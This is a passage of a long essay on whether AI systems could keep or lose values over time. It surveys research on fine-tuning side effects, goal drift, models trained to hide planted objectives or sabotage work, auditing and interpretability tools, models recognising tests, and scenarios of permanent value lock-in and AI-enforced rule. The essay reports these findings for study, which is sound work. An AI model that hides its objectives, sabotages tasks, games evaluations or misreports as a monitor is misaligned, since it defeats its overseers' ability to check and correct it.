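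When the first model had been told to love wolves, the second mentioned wolves in up to 50 percent of its answers, compared with 9 percent before fine-tuning, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. Both the fine-tuning and this test included a standard introduction telling the model that it was Qwen. When the test left out the introduction, the same fine-tuned model mentioned wolves only 13 percent of the time.

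The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues let the fine-tuning change all of the model's weights. It occurred only with LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a by-product of LoRA. That may not be the whole explanation, because Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in several OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

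A favourite animal is hardly a standing priority, and a preference that depends on a one-line introduction is closer to a habit than a value. The experiment is still a warning for anyone who wants to control what a new model inherits, because a person who read all 10,000 lists would have found nothing about wolves.

Fine-tuning can also have much broader effects than intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage was broad but affected some questions much more than others. The original model's internal activity as it read a question could be used to predict how well the fine-tuned model would answer it. So the fine-tuning may have partly brought out tendencies that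 the model already had.

If these models' values changed, the change was value drift, because the trainer had chosen only the narrow task. The models answered some questions badly and others fairly normally, which makes it harder to judge whether their values changed. Someone who had come to hate other people would probably show it on most subjects.

### Drift during long tasks

Developers usually leave a released model's weights unchanged until the next update. If the model's behaviour drifts during use, the cause is normally the text it is processing, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and the record of its own actions.

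Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received emails and news articles that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch. The drift score was how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget that the model invested in line with its assigned goal. A fall from 80 percent to 60 percent would give a score of 0.2.

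When the instructions stated only the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. When the instructions also said to ignore everything else, the drift nearly disappeared.

In a harder test, Arike and colleagues told the models to pursue profit first, as a step towards reducing emissions later. GPT-4o mini often failed to switch back to reducing emissions after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept shares it should have sold.

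Arike and colleagues tested whether models drift because their instructions are too far back in the text. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models mostly drifted much less. The models more likely drift because they continue the pattern of their own earlier actions, but the researchers consider the evidence for this only suggestive.

Arike and colleagues tested only goals that they gave the models as instructions, and an instruction to a fund manager is not one of the manager's values. Some of what they scored as drift could be a sign of stable values. The emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to care about. A model that gives up profits to reduce emissions might be acting on its training despite its instructions. The models did drift more towards reducing emissions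 than towards profits, though the messages pushing them each way may not have been equally persuasive.

Newer models do better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds with hardly any drift.

They then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 rounds, during which it drifted. A newer model took over with the full record of those rounds. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to drift. Across all the handover tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

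This is a little like a new official reading the office files and doing whatever the last official did. Several models recognised the correct goal but failed to follow it, for example by putting new money into the right shares without selling the wrong ones. Their predecessor's record had changed what they did, but apparently not their understanding of the goal.

Following a pattern can also preserve a goal. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions from profit to emissions after 15 rounds, without pointing out the change to the model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Whether this was a mistake depends on which instruction the models should have followed.

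### Drift during conversations

Lu and colleagues studied whether models stay in character as the helpful assistant. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with three models, and used the models' internal activity to measure how far the models moved from the assistant character. The models stayed close to it when they helped with coding or writing, but moved much further away when a user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

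Models that had moved away from the assistant character were also more likely to respond harmfully. In one conversation, a model eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Models can also drift without a human user. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that a model talking to itself drifted significantly within eight rounds.

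This drift looks more like a change of mood than a change of values. In Lu and colleagues' data, the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in how close the model's next reply was to the assistant character, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. How close a reply was to that character therefore depended mainly on what the user had just said, and much less on how close the model's earlier replies had been.

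In Kiley and Vaisey's terms, that is closer to a settled disposition under temporary influence than to active updating. The evidence is imperfect because the latest message also depends on how the conversation has gone. A new conversation starts from the same weights, so nothing carries over unless the developer gives the model a memory.

Lu and colleagues could also limit the models' drift directly, which Nixon could not have done with Blackmun. They kept the models' internal activity from moving too far from the assistant's usual range, which reduced harmful responses to a set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60 percent without making the models worse at other tasks.

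### A simulated society

An institution might want to preserve the values of a whole population, not just one founder. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested whether AI models can represent one. They created about 1,200 simulated people based on real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival to self-expression. (People at the survival end put economic and physical security first.)

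The simulated people were paired up for nearly 3,900 conversations on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, the model playing a person wrote a summary, including any effect on that person's values, and received it again before the next conversation. Another AI model then judged which values each person had expressed. Atif and colleagues ran the whole simulation with three different models:

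| Model | Expressed their assigned values at the start | Drifted later | Assigned traditional and survival values | Expressed traditional and survival values at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 1.9% | 10% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 3.9% | 10% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32% | 6.4% | 10% | 39% |

Few of the simulated people drifted, but the population's values ended up far from those of the real respondents. Most of the distortion was there from the start, because more than half of the simulated people never expressed their assigned values. The share of people with moderate values fell especially sharply, from 20 percent of the assigned population to 7 to 13 percent at the end.

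In a smaller test with 82 people, Atif and colleagues left out details such as age, religion and country, and gave the models only the assigned values. GPT-4o expressed those values correctly 71 percent of the time. When given the personal details, the models may have relied on what they associated with, say, an elderly farmer, instead of the values assigned to that particular farmer.

The study measures how well a model can act out someone else's values. A model that plays a devout farmer badly hasn't necessarily changed its own values. But the skill would matter to an institution that stored its founders' values in an AI system. If the system misrepresented the founders at the start, backups and error correction would preserve the mistake.

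The low drift rates are also less reassuring than they look. Atif and colleagues compared each person's first two conversations with their whole history, which includes those two, so the comparison understates any change. The average person had only about six conversations. If 1.9 percent of the people who hadn't yet drifted did so every six conversations, 85 percent would have drifted after 600.

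## Could AI systems verify each other's values?

Clara could not find out whether Farid would put a poor pupil ahead of a rich donor, because he had never faced the choice. If Farid were a computer program, she could put a thousand copies of him in simulated schools, each with a different pupil and donor. She could also pause a copy mid-decision and examine the computations behind its choice. Nobody can do this with a human candidate, so premise 4 of the argument about death, that people can't tell with confidence what a possible successor values, might apply much less to AI systems.

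### Testing copies

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution relying on AI systems could test them before copying them widely, after they had learned something important, or whenever a supervisor became suspicious. It would start with tests that need few resources and use more intensive ones only if it had some reason to worry. Testers could also simulate crises far more often than real ones happen, because disloyalty would do the most damage in a crisis.

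Testers can copy an AI system, which gives them options that someone interviewing a person doesn't have. A copy can't remember what testers asked the other copies, so it can't prepare. Testers can run the same saved state twice and change one detail, such as the size of the donor's gift. They can also teach some copies a new fact, then use an unchanged copy to help judge whether the others' goals have shifted.

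Even thousands of tests leave some doubt. If a system would act against its founder's values in a share *p* of situations, and the tests are independent, then

chance of passing *n* tests = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system that fails once in 1,000 decisions has a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests. If a system passes them all, testers can be fairly confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million decisions. Three million tests without a failure would lower that limit to about one in a million. Copies of an AI system could take that many tests between them, which no human candidate could do.

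Testers also need to know what counts as a failure. When the founder's goal is complicated, Finnveden and colleagues tentatively suggest a simpler check: whether a system tries to do what a central interpreter of the goal would want. Testers would then examine whether the system can predict the interpreter's rulings and whether it acts on its predictions. The predictions have clear right answers, because testers can consult the interpreter.

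Inspecting a system's computations could help explain its behaviour. For example, supervisors should worry if a system does well on every test but devotes much of its computation to working out whether it is being tested. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a team at OpenAI needed a lot of work to understand a small part of one neural network. They think that copies of a future AI system could do this work for every part. They also think that an institution that chose its systems partly for being easy to interpret, and put substantial resources into the analysis, would more likely than not be able to largely understand its systems' thinking.

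### One check for many copies

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) had earlier applied the idea to software emulations of human brains. An organisation would save an emulation, then put copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations while observing their software directly. If the copies proved loyal, the organisation could make billions more from the same saved state to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. It would soon delete each copy and start a fresh one, so that no copy's values had time to drift.

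Shulman thinks some people would agree to this, either because they would see a fresh copy as a continuation of themselves or because they care more about a cause than about survival. He points out that such a workforce could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

Relying on copies changes a founder's risk. Suppose a government needs 1,000 officials, and any person or AI system that passes its tests has a 95 percent chance of being loyal. If it hires 1,000 different people, about 50 will be disloyal. If it uses 1,000 copies of one system, there is a 95 percent chance that all of them are loyal and a 5 percent chance that none is. The expected number of loyal officials is the same, but the 950 loyal people can watch the other 50, whereas if the copies are disloyal, there is no loyal official to notice.

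Copies of one system are also poor judges of one another. If a system has learned a mistaken idea of loyalty, a copy with the same idea will approve of it. Similarly, Clara learns little from a second interview that misleads her in the same way as the first.

### Larger organisations

If an organisation could be sure all its members shared its aims, it might grow much larger than any company today. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) observes that larger companies have an advantage in many industries, but that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies eventually stop growing. He attributes much of that cost to people wanting different things. Managers have to monitor staff, for example, and people with private information have reasons not to share it.

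Dai's example of the last problem is a monopolist who doesn't know what each buyer would pay. Suppose a company sells a program that costs it $10 per customer to supply. One buyer would pay up to $100 and another up to $40, but neither will admit it for fear of a higher price. If the company has to set a single price, it earns $90 by charging $100 and $60 by charging $40. So it charges $100, and the second buyer goes without something worth $30 more to them than it costs to supply. If the company and the buyers were all copies of one AI system working for the same person, they could tell each other the true figures.

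Dai concludes that, for efficiency alone, copies of one AI system might as well run a whole economy. He expects some governments to see this and put all their productive resources under one system. He thinks organisations of emulated people would stay smaller, because choosing the best emulation for each job would bring in many different people's values, while using copies of one person for every job would be less productive.

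The AI researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling for human-level systems that are loyal to one person, but he raised two objections in the comments. The first was that sharing information takes effort even when everyone wants the same thing. Shah hadn't disagreed with the plans of the large companies he had worked in, but they were too big and complex to understand easily. Dai replied that an organisation could run its divisions almost as separate companies, with a chief executive who steps in when coordination would be worthwhile. Shah came to agree that differences in values are the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had remarked that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly.

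Shah's other objection was that laws already stop companies from gaining too much power, and he saw no strong reason to expect that to change. He was more worried about governments that no longer answer to their voters.

Dai's argument also requires all the organisation's members to want the same outcome, whichever of them benefits. Identical values don't guarantee this, because two copies of a greedy man would each want the same money for himself. Finnveden and colleagues expect this problem with copies of human brains, because each copy would pursue its own happiness.

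### What testers can miss

If Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had been an emulation, testers would have had to simulate more than a decade of cases, colleagues and national events before they saw her move to the left. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that testers may be unable to produce some inputs, especially long histories. They suggest supervising a system whenever it meets something unprecedented. An institution could also reset its systems often, so testers would only have to simulate short careers.

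A system may behave well in tests because it recognises them. Finnveden and colleagues answer that testers who are at least as capable as the system will notice any clue the system could, and can remove it. But current models can often recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

The answer also fails if the system is more capable than its testers. Finnveden and colleagues propose that each new system should be only slightly stronger than the last, and that several older systems with more computing time should check each of its decisions. This may work for some tasks and not others. Ten clerks can check a long column of figures faster than one accountant, but all ten may miss a fraud that none of them understands. Researchers have started to study the related problem of how weak models can teach stronger ones. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate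 alignment failures* mentions an experiment in which the company had Claude look for good ways to do this.

Testers' own values can also change during a test. Suppose an AI system reads a long philosophical argument and abandons its founder's religion. An unchanged copy that reads the same argument to find out what happened may abandon the religion too. Finnveden and colleagues hope that at least a few testers would be unaffected and could raise the alarm, after which the institution would reset all the AI systems. But copies tend to react alike, so the testers should differ from the system they examine. Testers could also monitor parts of the system's internal activity for a change of goals, without reading the argument that caused it.

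### Audits with planted flaws

To measure how well auditors find flaws, researchers need models whose flaws they already know, so they usually plant one by fine-tuning and ask other people or AI systems to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model 52 false beliefs about the scoring systems that developers use in training, such as that these systems prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. The model learned to seek high scores by acting on such beliefs, and further training taught it to hide this. Three of four teams identified this hidden objective.

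Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that played the same game later that year. It started with no more information about the objective than the human teams had, and it succeeded in only 13 percent of attempts, partly because it tended to stick with its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. They had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one. The agent also needed tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data, which outsiders usually lack.

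Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger experiment with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had gone through extra training not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It knew that there was a planted behaviour, but not what kind. Its success depended on its tools:

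| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Summaries of tests by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The attempt to make models honest backfired because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

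Models that the researchers had trained to have the behaviour using documents describing it were also easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples. The average success rate across all tools was only 22.2 percent on models that had learned from examples and had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Tools that used the models' internal activity helped somewhat on the easiest models, raising the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but they made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confessing.

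Some of the 14 behaviours are closer to values than others. One was a strong concern for animal welfare, which the agent found in 60 of 64 attempts using conversation alone. It rarely noticed when models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, because it had no particular reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. When a tool made these models write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then usually identified the behaviour.

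All 56 models had a planted flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included sound models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. Random guessing would get all five right once in 32 tries, or once in ten if the guesser knew there were three saboteurs, but the auditor had also found clear examples of sabotage by each of the three.

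This task was easier because the auditor knew he was looking for sabotage and the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide it. Working alone, the AI agent still flagged only one of the saboteurs. It almost always recognised the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them, many of which contained other odd behaviour. The harmless models also caused some concern, as one gave a plainly false report while acting as a monitor.

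These results may not carry over to flaws that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's internal activity, which may make planted flaws easier to find than flaws that arise more diffusely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

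### Reading internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. Some methods for interpreting them require the investigator to name a trait in advance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains one that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. The researcher describes a trait in words, and an automated process collects the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. Then

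persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Suppose a model's activations were just two numbers, averaging (5, 2) when it flatters the user and (1, 2) when it doesn't. The persona vector is the difference between these averages, (4, 0), so only the first number tracks flattery. If a new reply produces (4, 7), the model is three-quarters of the way from its plain manner to its flattering one, and the 7 is unrelated to flattery.

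An operator could use this to watch for gradual drift, as in the hospital system that learned to overrule its patients. Its score for respecting patients' wishes might have fallen year by year, but the operator would have seen this only if they had thought to measure that trait. A system can also change how it acts on a trait without the trait weakening.

Researchers also knew what to look for in the experiment described in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026). They gave two models three odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert. They then removed the part of each model's activations that a shared map of other models could explain, and searched the remainder for patterns linked to each objective. When they suppressed these patterns, expression of the planted objectives fell from 100 percent to zero, and answers on unrelated subjects stayed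 free of them. The control is impressive, but the researchers had planted the objectives themselves and used questions that brought them out. An auditor who didn't already suspect an objective would not know which questions to ask.

A copy of a model from before fine-tuning can help when nobody knows what to look for. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the next words that a model predicts before and after fine-tuning and lists those whose scores have risen most. For a model like the one that Marks and colleagues trained, the list included "chocolate". The method doesn't need a prior guess about what changed, though the researchers could check the words against a known list of the model's false beliefs. The results also depended on the text used. For example, colour words came up with Spanish or multilingual text, and one of the planted beliefs was that scoring systems give higher scores to Spanish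 answers containing colour words.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a more ambitious method, which translates activations into ordinary sentences. One model describes the activations, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have contained much of the information in the activations. In principle, an investigator can read these descriptions to look for flaws without knowing what kind to expect.

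*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the accompanying paper, reports that AI agents with this tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data. According to MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*, auditors discovered the model's hidden motive in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the tool, up from less than 3 percent without it.

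*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that the descriptions sometimes contain false claims, so auditors should confirm a recurring theme by other means. Its writer also worries that the descriptions would become less useful to auditors if developers rewarded models for harmless-looking ones.

### Who can verify whom?

Humans can find some bad values in AI systems, but they can't yet certify that a system has good ones. They can run thousands of tests in a few days, compare a model with earlier versions and measure a trait they have named. They are much worse at answering the open-ended question of what a model values, and they can't tell how many flaws they have missed, apart from those planted deliberately. Some of their evidence may also be getting weaker. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder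 to monitor.

AI systems can verify with near certainty whether two sets of weights are identical. An institution that never changed its systems would need little else after its first check. When a system has changed, AI auditors are useful mainly because they can read so much. The agent that flagged only one of three saboteurs had found evidence against the other two but failed to put it together. More capable agents may well overcome this weakness. Anthropic has also trained models to answer questions about their own activations, partly to uncover faults introduced by fine-tuning. Shared flaws are harder to fix, because adding more copies of an auditor, or more capable ones, doesn't make the auditors independent. AI systems will probably become better than humans at verifying AI, but if an institution's auditors and its other systems were all wrong in the same way, the institution would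 have no independent way to confirm it.

Rivals face further difficulties in verifying each other's AI systems. Anthropic has already tested OpenAI's models in simulated situations to learn what harmful actions they would attempt if they had the chance. But that was a cooperative exercise between companies, and verifying an arms treaty would be much harder. A government that lets inspectors examine its military AI risks revealing weaknesses or letting them copy it. It could also show them one model and use another, or retrain the approved model after the inspection.

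Shulman proposed a partial answer in which two states that distrust each other form joint inspection teams. Emulations from both sides would run inside a program whose code everyone can read. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and any of them could alert the world to a violation. Regular resets would stop them from passing military secrets to their own state. Each state would need to trust only its own inspectors, whose loyalty it had tested, but the states would still have to agree on what the inspectors may see.

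A government might not learn much about a rival's intentions even if it could inspect the rival's AI systems perfectly. If those systems faithfully obey the rival's president, the inspectors will find that the systems value obedience to the president, but they will still have to find out what the president wants.

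## Would values stop changing if death and hidden values no longer mattered?

An institution run by AI systems might be able to keep its values for a million years. That doesn't mean anyone will build one, and the result could be terrible if they did.

### Possible, likely or good?

Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that stability would be possible. MacAskill, in an essay for Forethought, argues that it is also fairly likely. He expects people to gain much more control over the future this century, and some of them to use it to entrench their beliefs, because rulers have often tried to do so. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. In England, Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but her effort failed because she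 died after five years on the throne and her half-sister Elizabeth I soon banned the Mass.

In a 2022 book, which Hanson reviewed in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill recommended a "long reflection". People would first make themselves safe from catastrophe, then spend perhaps centuries debating what a good society is before they did anything irreversible. He acknowledged the paradox that people may first have to make a few institutions permanent to stop bad values from becoming permanent.

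### From ten years to for ever

Several of the mechanisms in MacAskill's essay for Forethought would let rulers do without mortal, unpredictable heirs. He imagines that Stalin had copied his own mind into a computer in the 1950s, then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. (They would have had to trust one another, which might be hard for copies of Stalin.)

Rulers who did die could design their successors. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's too. A dictator whose subjects were all designed to support him would not need to spy on them. But designed successors could freeze a society's values even without a dictator. If American parents in 1950 had been able to choose their children's moral views, most would probably have chosen children who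 condemned homosexuality, and those children might have chosen the same for their own.

People might also edit themselves. A zealot could make himself permanently certain of his religion, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Some edits would last because they remove the reason to undo them, as when someone chooses both to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep that desire.

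A government doesn't need a permanent hold on power to begin with. Suppose it can be fairly sure of ruling for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and uses those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 5 percent chance of losing power in each period, then

chance of still ruling after *n* periods = 0.95ⁿ

years it has ruled by then = 10 × (2ⁿ − 1)

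After ten periods, or 10,230 years, the government has a 60 percent chance of still being in power. If it had instead faced a 5 percent risk of losing power every decade, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years would have been 0.6 percent.

Even if each period is twice as long as the last, the government's chance of surviving n periods, 0.95ⁿ, eventually shrinks to almost nothing. To rule for ever, it must also reduce the risk per period. If the risk halved each time, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the chance of permanent rule would be about 90 percent.

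MacAskill thinks this process may already be possible. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution, and versions of those values have lasted about 250 years. If the United States is first to develop AI far more capable than humans, and uses it to enforce institutions based on the same ideas, the founders will have shaped the very distant future even though they had no technology for doing so themselves.

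### Keeping rivals out

An undying ruler with loyal subjects could still lose a war. Most of these mechanisms therefore work only if nobody can disrupt them.

A single country or alliance could come to dominate the world. MacAskill considers this likely if AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, because accelerating progress magnifies a small lead. Suppose a country's capabilities double in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on. By its sixth doubling, it would be nearly nine times as capable as a rival following the same path three months behind. If both countries' capabilities instead doubled every year, a three-month lead would never put one more than 19 percent ahead.

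Rivals could also survive without being able to conquer one another, which MacAskill thinks could happen in space. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. If whoever settles a star can always defend it, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them, but MacAskill expects such advances to end once almost nothing is left to discover. New technology would then also stop disrupting societies from within.

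Hanson doubts that one power would come to dominate. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that immortal beings can go on competing. Bacteria compete, and until recently biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal. Hanson thinks MacAskill's forecast depends on one AI system rapidly outgrowing everyone else, which he considers unlikely. He expects that even a power that took over the Earth would meet competitors from other planets in roughly a billion years. Hanson was reviewing MacAskill's 2022 book. The later essay relies less on a single winner, since a stalemate among the stars would be enough to lock values in.

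Hanson also describes how values could settle without a ruler. If competition continued long enough in a stable environment, it might favour one set of values until nearly everyone held it. He guesses that values would converge much faster under a central authority that regulated competition, so he worries about some of MacAskill's own proposals, such as international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. An authority strong enough to enforce such rules might also be strong enough to impose its values on everyone.

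### Values that people can edit

The technology that lets a zealot make his values permanent would also let other people change theirs. It is now hard to make yourself want different things. If it became easy, values might change much faster than they ever have through births and deaths.

AI systems that faithfully served people would not necessarily slow this down. Suppose they do whatever people want, but also affect what people want, through conversation, entertainment and treatments for the brain. When people's wishes change, the systems' aims change too, and the systems then help shape the next set of wishes. Nothing in this process keeps people's wishes close to the original ones. If people approve an edit each year that changes 2 percent of their priorities, only about 13 percent of the original priorities remain after a century. People at the start might have rejected the result,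 so this could be value drift even though people approved each step at the time.

Very capable AI systems could predict this, and people who disliked the prospect could ask the systems to prevent it. To do so, the systems would have to stop later generations from changing their own values, which is a form of lock-in. A compromise would be to protect only a few general features, such as concern for other people's suffering, and leave the rest open, though someone would still have to choose those features.

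Rapid change could also lock in values by accident, because some edits to people's values prevent them from changing those values again. Suppose that each year, 1 percent of the people who can still change their values choose such an edit. After a century, 63 percent of people would have fixed values, and after three centuries 95 percent would. People would end up with the values they couldn't give up, which might not be the ones that most people had found convincing.

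### Successors who may value anything

One reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, objected that natural selection would continue among undying institutions with conflicting values, which might fight until one wiped out another.

Selection might seem to matter little among very capable agents. An agent that loves leisure can see that hard workers would otherwise outcompete it, so it can work just as hard now and enjoy itself when it is safe. If every agent did this, they would all behave alike while the competition lasted, and competition couldn't favour one set of values over another.

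The agent must still check that its successors will want leisure when the time comes, which takes effort. An agent that is happy for any successor to hold power can skip the checks. Suppose two AI companies start at the same size. The careful one checks every new generation of its systems and doubles in size every 12 months, while the careless one skips the checks and doubles every 10 months. After 50 years, the careful company has doubled 50 times and the careless one 60 times, so the careless one is 1,024 times as large.

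Its values will have drifted, of course. If only 90 percent of the systems that hold the founder's values pass them on at each doubling, the share of the company that still holds them after 60 doublings is

0.9⁶⁰ = 0.18 percent

But 0.18 percent of a company 1,024 times as large is still 1.8 times the size of the careful company, so a founder who cared only about spreading her own values would have done better to skip the checks. If only 80 percent had passed on her values at each doubling, she would have done far worse, because the part that still held them would have been less than 0.2 percent of the careful company's size.

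Competition might therefore favour agents that copy their values fairly well but not perfectly, and the errors would keep supplying new values for selection to act on. Human history offers some support for this, since the governments that police their citizens' opinions most strictly have not become the most powerful.

The pressure depends on how much is left to gain, though. Growing fast helps a company when it can claim empty star systems or untried designs, but no company can keep doubling forever. When growth stops, a careful company loses much less by checking its successors. The argument therefore supports drift during a long expansion better than drift that never ends. A world government could also make everyone check their successors, although its own departments might still compete for budgets and staff.

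Some people expect drift to continue because any population with variation and selection tends to change, and they see no reason why AI systems should be an exception when bacteria and humans are not. But error correction could remove most of the variation among AI systems, and a group that controlled most of the world's computers could prevent much of the selection. Drift may be the default, but it isn't inevitable if somebody has the power and the desire to stop it.

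### One funeral at a time

Whether stable values would be good depends partly on how generational turnover has affected people so far. If Max Planck was right that science advances as older scientists die, moral progress might also depend on older people dying.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of Planck's idea. From a list of 12,935 leading life scientists, they found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They identified 3,076 small research fields in which these scientists had recently worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientists had lived.

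After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the field than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Since collaborators had produced only about 11 percent of the work, total output rose by about 5 percent, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The rise among non-collaborators was largest for the papers that other scientists later cited most:

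| How often scientists cited the paper | Change in non-collaborators' papers |
|---|---|
| Least-cited quarter | −3% |
| Top 25 percent, excluding the top 5 | +13% |
| Top 5 percent, excluding the top 1 | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

(The figure for the least-cited quarter is not statistically distinguishable from zero.)

Most of the new papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the field while the star was alive. These papers addressed the field's main questions but drew on newer ideas and on research from outside the field. They didn't usually overturn what the field already believed.

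Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous scientist, rather than because the stars deliberately kept them out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the main American funder, and only three edited journals. The rise was about 13 percent in the fields of the more highly cited stars, and only about 4 percent, too small to be statistically significant, in the fields of the others. There was some evidence that fewer outsiders entered when the star's collaborators sat on funding panels.

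Planck, by contrast, thought that established scientists refuse to change their minds. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do. If newcomers are instead afraid to compete with a star, the star could solve the problem by retiring.

The effect was also small and uncertain for stars who died at an advanced age, and those are the deaths that a cure for ageing would mostly prevent. The newcomers didn't publish more overall, but shifted their work from other subjects into the dead star's field. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their positions "a bit too long". But the published version describes the implications for social welfare as ambiguous, partly because a leading scientist can help a young field develop and the prospect of leading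 one may encourage people to take risks.

### Do morals advance in the same way?

Science is only weak evidence about morals. Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's value, but scientists can also check its claims by experiment, and moral change has no comparable test. People usually judge past changes by the values those changes left them with, so a change that lasted tends to look like progress to those who grew up after it.

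Turnover can also replace better values with worse ones. If support for democracy really has fallen with each new generation of Americans since the 1940s, most defenders of democracy would consider that a change for the worse. Planck's idea supports turnover only if newcomers tend to bring better ideas, or if people can tell which new ideas are better.

The finding about deterrence may apply beyond science. A dominant bishop or party leader could discourage dissent the way a famous biologist can, and people might speak more freely after such a leader died. The finding seems less relevant to the opinions of a whole country, because one person rarely keeps millions quiet. Many Americans, for example, came to accept same-sex relationships without anyone having to die first.

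### The price of turnover

In *Against immortality?*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) argues more broadly that death may do society some good. He imagines a button that would have made people immune to ageing and disease 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 years ago, and leans towards not pressing it. He mainly fears that a dictator would have conquered the world and kept control of it. He also worries that people with a stake in the existing order would have suppressed new ideas, and observes that the death of even a beloved relative can be freeing. He would gladly make lives 50 percent longer today, but is much more hesitant about making them 100 times as long.

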